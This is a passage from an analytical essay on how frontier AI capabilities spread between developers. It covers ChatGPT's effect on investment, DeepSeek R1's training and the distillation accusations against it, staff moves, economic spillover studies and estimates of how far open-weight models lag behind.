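Before the two settled on 2–5%, Christiano had argued that ChatGPT made such an impression because the public had not realised how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out, so the sensible measure was how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. The later arithmetic mostly leaves out this objection.

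GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If it would have drawn in the same money, the extra investment that ChatGPT caused lasted only those 15 weeks. By the formula above, a 5% increase over that period gains

$$0.4 \times 0.05 \times 15 = 0.3 \text{ weeks}$$

or about two days. Even with Oliver's highest multiplier of 5, the gain is a week and a half. Replaceability therefore has more power over the answer than the multiplier does, for anyone who accepts Christiano's objection in full. His own one to four weeks is well above two days, so he evidently thought that some of ChatGPT's effect would have outlasted GPT-4's arrival.

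The 15 weeks between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 also cast doubt on the top of Oliver's range, 16 weeks. ChatGPT could have brought AGI forward by that much only if GPT-4 would have fallen well short of the same effect, or if the early start compounded.

Brockman's account supports Christiano here. He says OpenAI had finished GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, was convinced that GPT-4 would change the world, and was preparing its servers for the launch. But he was speaking four years later, and nobody knows whether GPT-4 would have reached the public in the same cheap and convenient form if ChatGPT had not been such a success.

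The answer also depends on what attracts investors. In 2023, a participant in another online discussion described two possibilities. If money and talent start flowing at the first big burst of excitement and then take time to build up, every week between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 matters. If investment instead follows the best capabilities and revenue that people can see, ChatGPT's release date hardly matters once GPT-4 is out. He guessed that the truth lies in between. He also argued that the companies doing most of the frontier work already had enough money to go at nearly full speed during those months, and that releasing ChatGPT later would have delayed attention from politicians as well as investors. If regulation would have slowed AI down, that delay offsets some of the benefit of withholding ChatGPT.

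### Guesses about whole companies

He was answering a commenter who blamed Anthropic for part of the rush. The commenter guessed, without a calculation, that Anthropic's existence had brought timelines forward by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later without a competitor close behind. Anthropic had an unreleased assistant of its own in 2022, so OpenAI had some reason to worry about coming second. But Brockman gives a different motive for the timing of ChatGPT, and says that OpenAI waited about six months before launching GPT-4.

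Even if Anthropic did hurry OpenAI by three months, AGI would not necessarily arrive three months sooner. The participant who had described the two kinds of investor pointed out that research on the next model continues while a finished product waits for release. The commenter answered that early releases attract talent and money whose effects build up, so three months would be a minimum. The participant replied that demonstrations exciting enough to do this were bound to come before AGI anyway, so having them all three months earlier would bring AGI forward by at most three months. That seems right unless the early money paid for something slow to build, such as a chip factory, whose absence would otherwise have delayed progress later.

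*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* takes the milder view that Anthropic shortens timelines "at least a little" by pressuring OpenAI to release products less carefully. At the other extreme, one commenter thought OpenAI had shortened timelines by three to seven years by scaling GPT-2 to GPT-3 and investing in RLHF. That guess covers OpenAI's whole research programme rather than one release, so it doesn't directly contradict Christiano's estimate of weeks. But it does conflict with Cottier's six-month estimate of how replaceable OpenAI's work on GPT-3 was.

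Google has since put pressure on OpenAI as well. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own "code red" over Google's Gemini 3. According to Goldman, he postponed OpenAI's advertising plans so that more people could work on ChatGPT. By then several companies could provoke such a reaction, so it would be hard to say which of them was responsible for the field's pace.

### What the later boom can tell us

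The $10 billion now looks small next to the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which Tom's Hardware put at about $410 billion in 2025, with about $725 billion planned for 2026. Not all of that is for AI, but the four companies' 2026 plans exceed the highest figure Oliver used for worldwide AI investment in 2023. OpenAI alone was counting on raising another $100 billion at the end of 2025, according to Goldman.

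Spending figures from 2026 would look the same whether ChatGPT caused the boom or only started it a few months early, so they don't show that Oliver's estimate was far too low. Companies made these spending plans after three more years of better models and rising revenue, and GPT-4 or a Google chatbot might have started the same boom in the spring of 2023.

Even a short head start can look enormous in dollars. The planned spending for 2026 is 77% above that of 2025. If ChatGPT had moved the whole boom forward by 15 weeks and changed nothing else, then at that growth rate, 2026 spending would be higher by a factor of

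$$1.77^{15/52} \approx 1.18$$

About $110 billion of the $725 billion would then be due to ChatGPT, which is eleven times Oliver's figure and in a single year. AGI would still arrive at most 15 weeks sooner, and probably less, because progress also depends on things that extra money speeds up only a little, such as training engineers and building chip factories.

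## How capabilities spread when developers keep their methods secret

OpenAI published GPT-3's design and settings in 2020. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and again withheld the training method. Four months later DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming contests, and described how it had trained the model.

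There are three obvious explanations for such a short gap. OpenAI's demonstration may have shown DeepSeek what to build, DeepSeek may already have been working on a similar model, or it may have trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek was close to finishing its own model, o1 did little to speed it up. If it learned from outputs, hiding the method won't do much to stop competitors from catching up while the model is on sale.

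### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a text predictor with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming six FLOP per active parameter per token. That is between a fifteenth and a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o.

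They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error:

1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition problem in mathematics.
2. It generates 16 answers, each with its reasoning.
3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward.
4. The training algorithm makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

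The algorithm scores each answer against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is the reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a base model that is sometimes right.

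DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this stage of training, which gave it no worked solutions to imitate. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek made R1 from the same base model. It trained R1 on a few thousand tidied-up examples of reasoning, with more reinforcement learning, and on about 800,000 further examples. Of these, 600,000 were examples of reasoning produced by an intermediate version of R1.

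| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

OpenAI reported the o1 scores itself. On these figures, R1 had caught up with o1 in reasoning but answered far fewer factual questions correctly, as one would expect if DeepSeek had found the training method but had a weaker base model.

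Training R1 on top of its base model cost $294,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The $294,000 leaves out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, so it is a poor measure of what R1 cost to develop.

### Copying, following or independent discovery

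In January 2025, news reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Scientific American reports that during peer review at *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They accepted that the base model had taken in AI-written text from the web. Guo and colleagues say that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

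DeepSeek says the base model's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. If that is right, the answers on those pages came from older models that did not reason the way o1 does. OpenAI also showed o1's users only a summary of its reasoning, so there was less to copy. R1-Zero is the best evidence for the denial, because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model and the result still matched o1 on AIME.

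As a control, Guo and colleagues applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone could have trained it on o1's outputs. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. So the method works without o1's outputs, though 22.3% is far below DeepSeek-R1's 79.8%. The result is also somewhat at odds with the paper's report that early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Qwen2-Math's specialisation in mathematics may explain the difference.

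All of this relies on DeepSeek's description of data it has not published. A reviewer complains in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* that the main text describes the training data in a single sentence, although the supplement gives much more detail. The closest thing to an independent check is other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs, but that these attempts suggest its recipe is good enough not to need them. Even if the recipe works without those outputs, DeepSeek could still have used them.

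The main evidence that DeepSeek was already working toward o1-style reasoning before o1 appeared is the scoring rule above. DeepSeek's researchers published it in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, as a way to train models on mathematics. A training run on Qwen2-Math before September 2024 would be stronger evidence. One sentence in the R1 paper could mean that DeepSeek did one that early, but it more likely means only that Alibaba released Qwen2-Math before o1, because the run's stated purpose was to use a base model that had never seen o1-style reasoning.

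The timing doesn't show clearly whether DeepSeek and Alibaba were responding to o1. R1-Zero took 198 hours to train on 512 chips and R1 took about 80 more, less than 12 days in all, so DeepSeek could have started well after o1-preview and still finished by January. Alibaba released its own reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, before the end of 2024. That both companies released the same kind of model within months of o1 suggests they were responding to it, but both could also have been following the same published research.

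DeepSeek's failed experiments suggest that it didn't have OpenAI's recipe. Early in R1's development, the team tried rewarding individual steps of the reasoning and tried a search method borrowed from game-playing programs, and neither worked well enough. A team with the recipe would presumably have skipped whatever OpenAI had already ruled out. Most likely, DeepSeek had the algorithm and a strong base model of its own, and seeing o1 convinced the company that training for long reasoning was worth a large effort. How many months that saved is unknown. The dates of DeepSeek's first experiments with this kind of training would help answer that more than anything in the paper.

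OpenAI's secrecy kept a working method from most of the field for only about four months, until DeepSeek released R1. In the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which allowed others to check and improve its algorithms. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all the work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have taken some inspiration from R1. If o1 prompted R1, part of R1's influence is also a spillover from OpenAI's project, even though OpenAI did not explain its method.

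### Learning from another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce them. The student's parameters θ change so as to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the question, y_t is the token at position t of the stronger model's answer, and p_θ is the probability the student gives that token after seeing everything before it. This is ordinary next-token training on unusually good text. Companies routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

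To measure how well it works, Guo and colleagues trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the other on the 800,000 examples from R1's own training.

| Test | Own reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
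| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the number used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3-Base. So a follower with access to good outputs can use very little data to skip an expensive stage of training.

A developer that distills a stronger model still needs a pre-trained model to start from. Every student in the experiment was a model that Alibaba or Meta had already fully pre-trained. None of the students matched R1 on any reported test, and the gains were uneven. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME against 9.3% for GPT-4o, but did much worse than GPT-4o on graduate-level science and on one of the two programming tests. Guo and colleagues conclude that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

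Distillation mostly helps followers catch up. It can advance the frontier only indirectly, for instance if a cheap imitator forces the leader to release its next model sooner. The exception is when a developer has the stronger model grade a student model's answers during reinforcement learning, because the student can then find solutions that the grader would not have written. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude as a grader in this way.

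### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation after R1 came out, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the charge in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

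In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, in addition to the 13 million from MiniMax. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If Anthropic identified the traffic correctly, competitors can start collecting a model's outputs for training within a day of its release.

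EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* gives Anthropic's figures from September, which are much larger. The figures cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily rates.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Period in 2026 | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
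| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have gathered more exchanges in one day than the 800,000 examples it used to distil R1. The February figure of 150,000 exchanges is less than a fifth of 800,000. But developers throw away many exchanges as unusable for training, and counts of exchanges don't measure how much any model improved.

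Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has not given a figure, and it has an interest in the answer because it competes with these companies and supports US limits on chip exports to China. It argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. Anthropic says it is highly confident about which companies were responsible, and that other firms saw the same activity in some cases. Outsiders can't easily check this because the companies that sell the models hold the logs.

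Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, made similar allegations on 8 September 2026. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that China-based firms had targeted American models since at least late 2024. That period overlaps with R1's development, but the agencies gave the date for the firms as a group, not for DeepSeek specifically. The agencies are not commercial rivals of the accused firms, so their allegations are stronger evidence than Anthropic's alone, though they may have relied partly on logs from the American developers.

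EconoTimes reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound". *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. DeepSeek's statement to the *Nature* referees is more specific than either response, but it covers only R1 and only reasoning examples from OpenAI, so it doesn't address Anthropic's later claims about Claude. Computer Weekly points out that the American companies are themselves accused of using other people's data without permission. Those accusations affect how much sympathy the companies deserve, but not how fast capabilities spread.

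New safeguards may provide a better test of how much distillation matters. In October 2026 Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%. If that figure holds up and other American companies achieve the same reduction, the accused companies should fall further behind in the areas where they relied most on distillation. If they keep pace, distillation probably mattered less than Anthropic believes, or they have found other ways to get the data.

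### People who change jobs

Researchers who leave a company take knowledge of its experiments with them, including failures that were never published and can't be inferred from a model's outputs. Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind may be an example.

The best statistical evidence comes from outside the frontier. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace the movement of AI workers among over 16,000 US firms. They then tested whether a firm becomes more productive when it hires from firms that have invested heavily in AI. Leaving out other terms, their model has the form

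$$\ln Y = a + \alpha \ln K + \beta \ln L + \gamma \ln S$$

where Y is a firm's output, K its capital, L its labour, and S the AI investment of the firms from which it hires AI workers. A positive γ means that a firm gains from money that other firms spent.

They find a substantial gain, two to three times as large as the equivalent for ordinary information technology, after adjusting for workforce size. They cite an earlier estimate by Tambe and Hitt that firms hiring experienced IT workers gain the equivalent of 20–30% of what the workers' former employers earn from their own IT investment. The AI gain is large when hires come from firms that have few layers of management and habitually experiment quickly, but small otherwise.

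Successful firms may attract better people, which would produce the same pattern without any spillover. Wang and colleagues try to rule this out using differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival, and their result holds. These rules affect how easily people move but shouldn't otherwise affect a firm's productivity.

The study covers firms in general rather than frontier developers, and its data stop in 2023. Most of the firms use AI to sell something else, and higher productivity at a retailer does not speed up the development of more capable models. Frontier developers do resemble the firms whose former employees were most valuable, since they experiment constantly. That is a reason to expect an effect among frontier developers, but the study does not measure it. The field as a whole also speeds up only if a researcher's new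 employer gains more from the move than the old one loses.

The pay that frontier developers offer suggests they value what these people know. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025. The middle of that range is about the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final training run given in the opening section. Some of the money pays for talent that doesn't depend on a former employer's secrets, though no one can say how much. Meta also cut more than 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that hiring top people doesn't guarantee results.

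### What secrecy closes and what it leaves open

A company that sells access to a model but hides its method is much more exposed than one that keeps the model for its own use.

| Channel | Method secret, model on sale | Model kept inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods and tools | Closed until someone else publishes | Closed until someone else publishes |
| Proof that something is possible | Open | Mostly closed, apart from rumours |
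| Distillation | Open, though safeguards may narrow it | Closed, barring theft |
| Staff moves | Open | Open |
| Investment and rivalry | Open | Open to whatever investors and rivals hear |

Keeping methods secret slows other developers somewhat. DeepSeek had to find out for itself that two promising approaches were not worth pursuing, and a weaker team might have given up. But a secret lasts only until one capable competitor chooses to publish. Even after closed developers stopped publishing their methods, developers of open-weight models trailed them by months rather than years.

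People who worry about capabilities externalities disagree about how much the second column of the table would achieve. In an online discussion about whether companies should have to disclose their internal progress, one participant feared that disclosure would greatly speed up rivals by pointing them in the right direction and helping them raise money. Another thought that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is going on anyway, and that secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed. Tunstall makes the related point that, without published methods, outsiders find it very hard to judge whether a system is dangerous.

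Secrecy could speed up the field by encouraging companies to spend more on research, since a company that expects rivals to copy its discoveries within months has less reason to pay for them. But competitors would then have to repeat each other's failed experiments, using chips that could have run new ones.

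## Statistical studies of many models

Case studies such as those of GPT-3 and R1 depend on a few people's memories and on what each company chose to publish. Economists who study research in other industries can use data from many firms. They relate each firm's results to other firms' research, giving more weight to firms with similar technology. But those firms are often competitors too, so a firm may learn from their research but also lose customers to them. In 2013 Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen published a way to separate the two effects. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) applies it to 1,985 US firms, with data up to 2015.

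### How economists separate learning from lost sales

Lucking and colleagues describe each firm by a list T of the shares of its patents in 426 technology classes. The closeness of firms i and j is

$$\text{TECH}_{ij} = \frac{T_i \cdot T_j}{\lVert T_i \rVert \, \lVert T_j \rVert}$$

which is 0 if the two firms share no classes and 1 if their shares are identical. Suppose one firm has half its patents in chips and half in displays, while another patents only in chips. Their closeness is 0.71. If the second firm has accumulated $100 million worth of research, it adds $71 million to the pool from which the first might learn. The same calculation with sales by industry gives a second pool, of research done by competitors. The two pools differ because some firms use similar technology to make different products, and others compete with different technology.

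When the technology pool grows by 10%, a firm's sales rise by about 2.3% with the same labour and capital. Research by competitors has no clear effect on a firm's productivity, but a 10% increase in it lowers the ratio of the firm's market value to its assets by about 0.8%.

A surge in demand could raise both research and sales across an area of technology without anyone learning from anyone else. To rule this out, Lucking and colleagues also use changes in tax credits, which alter the cost of research for reasons that have little to do with demand. The effect on productivity remains, but the effect on market value falls by two-thirds. They estimate that an extra dollar of research returns 58% to society, including 14% to the firm that pays for it, so about three-quarters of the gain goes to others.

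If frontier AI were like the average industry in this sample, spillovers would be large. The evidence for rivalry is weaker. When competitors' research grows by 10%, a firm raises its own research spending relative to sales by only about 0.5%. (The paper's text says 5.4%, but its coefficient is 0.054.)

The method is hard to apply to frontier developers because there are only a handful of them, they don't publish consistent research budgets, and patents are a poor record of what a company learned from a training run. They also use similar technology to sell similar products, so the two pools would be nearly the same and a regression couldn't separate them. Wang, Feng and Sun's study of hiring uses job moves instead of patents, but it covers US firms in general. Studies of AI progress therefore tend to compare the finished models.

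### Compute, shared progress and "secret sauce"

The most relevant comparison is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. The main measure is the score y on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. Their equation is

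$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and rises without limit as the score approaches 100%. On the right, β₀ is a constant and the other terms divide up the differences between models:

- **Scaling:** C is the model's training compute, and β_c is the gain from each tenfold increase.
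- **Shared progress:** δ is the same for every model from a given period. The study has three periods of nine to twelve months.
- **Developer effect:** ν is a developer's lasting advantage, such as private data or better engineering. Mertens and colleagues call it "secret sauce".
- **Model effect:** ε is whatever remains, including luck and specialisation.

The estimate of β_c is 0.79. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30.2%, or −0.84 in log-odds. Ten times the compute would take it to −0.05, a score of 49%. Shared progress between the first and last periods is worth 0.69, which would take it to 46%. To express this as compute, divide by β_c:

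$$10^{0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$$

A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a similar developer in the last. That is a large reduction, but by the study's figures the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. This difference in compute contributes 0.79 × log₁₀ 5,000, or about 2.9.

| Component | Change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, in log-odds | Equivalent change in compute |
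|---|---|---|
| Scaling | +2.9 | 5,000 times |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | 7.5 times |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | about 2 times |
| Model effect | −1.3 | about 1/45 |
| Total (30.2% to 84.6%) | +2.5 | |

Scaling alone accounts for more than the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. When Mertens and colleagues break down each model's score instead of the difference between the two, scaling accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. This is why they say compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation.

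Developer effects are also large, but only for some companies. Compared with small developers, Microsoft and Nvidia get about 60 times as much from their compute, and DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are around 10 times, but their standard errors are nearly as large as the effects themselves. The study therefore can't show whether the American companies that paid for the largest runs had a large secret advantage. Models from the same developer also vary widely. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and period.

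### How reliable the compute figures are

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues took their figure of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that estimates the size of unpublished models. That figure looks much too high. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and big runs typically reach around 40% of that. At that rate, the opening section's example of 60,000 chips running for 120 days would give 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a sixteenth of the study's figure. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would give only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly a third of the study's figure.

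With the lower compute estimate and the same coefficients, scaling contributes about 2.0 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the total. GPT-4.5's poor model effect shrinks from −1.3 to about −0.4, so its apparent inefficiency may come largely from the estimate of its compute.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI models, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. They again found that scaling was the main cause of progress at the frontier. But they put V3's compute at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, about 19 times what DeepSeek's own description implies. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the May 2025 version of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. The higher figure matches a calculation that counts all of V3's parameters, not just those it uses for each token.

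By DeepSeek's description, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, so scaling contributes 0.5 in log-odds rather than 1.5. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and V3 scored 73.2%, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. Compute would then explain about a quarter of the improvement, and better methods and data most of the rest. The table for this comparison also contains an error, since its components add up to 1.2 but it gives a total of 2.5.

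A proper correction would recalculate compute for every model of this type and re-estimate the equation, which could change all the coefficients. Until someone does that, the finding that compute dominates is fairly reliable for GPT-4.5 but doubtful for DeepSeek.

### Where spillovers appear in the equation

A spillover can appear in any term of the equation. Even if compute explains most frontier progress, developers may therefore gain much from each other's discoveries, and a large training run may speed up its rivals considerably.

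Most importantly, a rival's compute may be a response to the leader. Suppose a company planned to use three times as much compute for its next model, but sees a competitor's success and uses ten times as much. The extra compute is worth

$$0.79 \times \log_{10}(10/3) \approx 0.41$$

in log-odds, more than half as much as all the shared progress in the study. The regression would count all of it as scaling. GPT-3's influence on DeepMind and Google would have appeared mostly in this term, since Cottier thinks they learned above all that large models were worth paying for. ChatGPT's effect on investment would appear there too.

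The shared-progress term, δ, has the opposite problem, because it includes improvements that have nothing to do with spillovers from leading developers. It rises if ten companies independently discover the same way to clean their data, if academics publish a better method, or if more test questions end up in training data. Shared progress was also uneven. The estimate was 0.70 for the middle period and 0.69 for the last, so on these figures shared progress stopped after the middle of 2024. That may be statistical noise, but if knowledge had spread steadily from one large run after another, the estimate should have risen further.

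Developer effects can also hide spillovers. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" among the possible ingredients of secret sauce, so a company that trains on a competitor's outputs could appear to have a private advantage. Because each developer has only one effect for the whole period, anything a developer learns partway through ends up in the model effects.

The study gives a rough upper limit for one channel, the spread of methods that leading developers published or leaked. If all shared progress came from these methods, they would account for 0.7 of the 2.5 separating Llama 2 70B from GPT-4.5, or a little over a quarter. That would be the combined contribution of all the leaders over about 20 months, so a single run would account for only part of it. The limit doesn't cover investment and rivalry, or knowledge that the study counts under developer and model effects.

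The data are also a poor guide to recent progress. They end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, including o1, because the study has no figures for the compute these models use while answering. This leaves out the most visible case of a capability spreading in that period, from o1 to R1. Frontier progress appears less dependent on compute when the ten models are added, though compute remains the largest factor. The study's other test, a set of difficult math problems called MATH Level 5, gives similar results, with shared progress equivalent to using 11 times as much compute.

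### Yearly rates of progress

Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given performance with less compute. Mertens and colleagues don't give yearly rates, but their results imply some. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19.5 months apart, so a gain of 7.5 times is

$$7.5^{12/19.5} \approx 3.5 \text{ times a year}$$

The figure changes a great deal with the models and the test.

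| What the estimate covers | Gain over the whole period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Major developers only | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| All models, MMLU-Pro | 7.5 times | 3.5 times |
| All models, MATH Level 5 | 11 times | 4.4 times |
| Larger models of major developers | 51 times | 11 times |

The yearly gains, and the figures of 2.2 and 51, are calculated from the study's results. The estimate for major developers alone is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The 51 is so high partly because β_c is only 0.47 for the larger models. When extra compute helps little, a gain from better methods is equivalent to a very large increase in compute. In log-odds, the corresponding estimates are much closer together, at 0.31 and 0.80. A single yearly rate is also misleading if some methods help large models more than small ones, and it takes controlled experiments to establish whether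 they do.

Catch-up progress is faster. It measures how quickly compute falls for the smallest model that reaches a fixed score. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to pass 15% on MMLU-Pro was Google's Flan-UL2, which used 10²³·¹ FLOP. By the end of the data 26 months later, it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth as much. Compute therefore fell at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold over the period, or roughly 60-fold a year.

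Those numbers overstate how much less compute it now takes to train a model from scratch. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down one of its larger models and retraining what remained on the larger model's outputs. The 10²¹·⁴ FLOP is enough to train Minitron 4B on only about 100 billion tokens, so it can't include the compute used to train the larger model. Tracking the single most efficient model also gives a faster rate than tracking the average, because it selects the luckiest of many attempts.

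More recent pairs of models show how hard it is to estimate the rate of progress in methods from a single comparison. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of R1 matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, on a general index of capabilities, with an eighth of the compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores slightly above xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, with about 1/86 of the compute. If the second gap reflected ordinary progress, methods would be improving several thousandfold a year. But GPT-5 had already beaten Grok 4 by August 2025 with about an eighth of its compute. Either Grok 4 was unusually inefficient, or the estimate of its compute, which Epoch AI labels speculative, is wrong.

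### How far open-weight models lag behind

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones seems like a more direct measure of how fast capabilities spread. The lag is how much earlier a closed model first did at least as well as a given open-weight model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it using the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at that time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long GLM would need to catch up with it.

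Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, and at four months in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results with longer lags for particular skills: about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities, as mentioned in the opening section. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes a gap that has stayed between roughly three and seven months since R1.

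Much of this variation comes from the choice of measure. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to an average of 8 points on its index, which it compares with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so the gap would be about twice as long if measured by OpenAI's pace. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148 to 159 and GPT-5.5 a range of 155 to 166, so the increase from three months to four is weak evidence of a real change.

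The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Developers can train for public tests, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. A participant in an online discussion compared public and private tests and found that the gap was almost twice as long on the private ones. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses some tests that may make the gap look larger, according to Interconnects. The center's programming tests, like those behind Epoch AI's index, also give every model the same simple tools instead of the more elaborate ones that developers train their models to use.

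### Why a steady lag fits both strong spillovers and none

Even a perfect measurement of the lag between a leader and a follower would be little help in estimating how much the leader sped up the field. Suppose the leader reaches three successive levels of capability in months 0, 12 and 24, and the follower reaches them in months 4, 16 and 28. This constant four-month lag could arise in two quite different ways.

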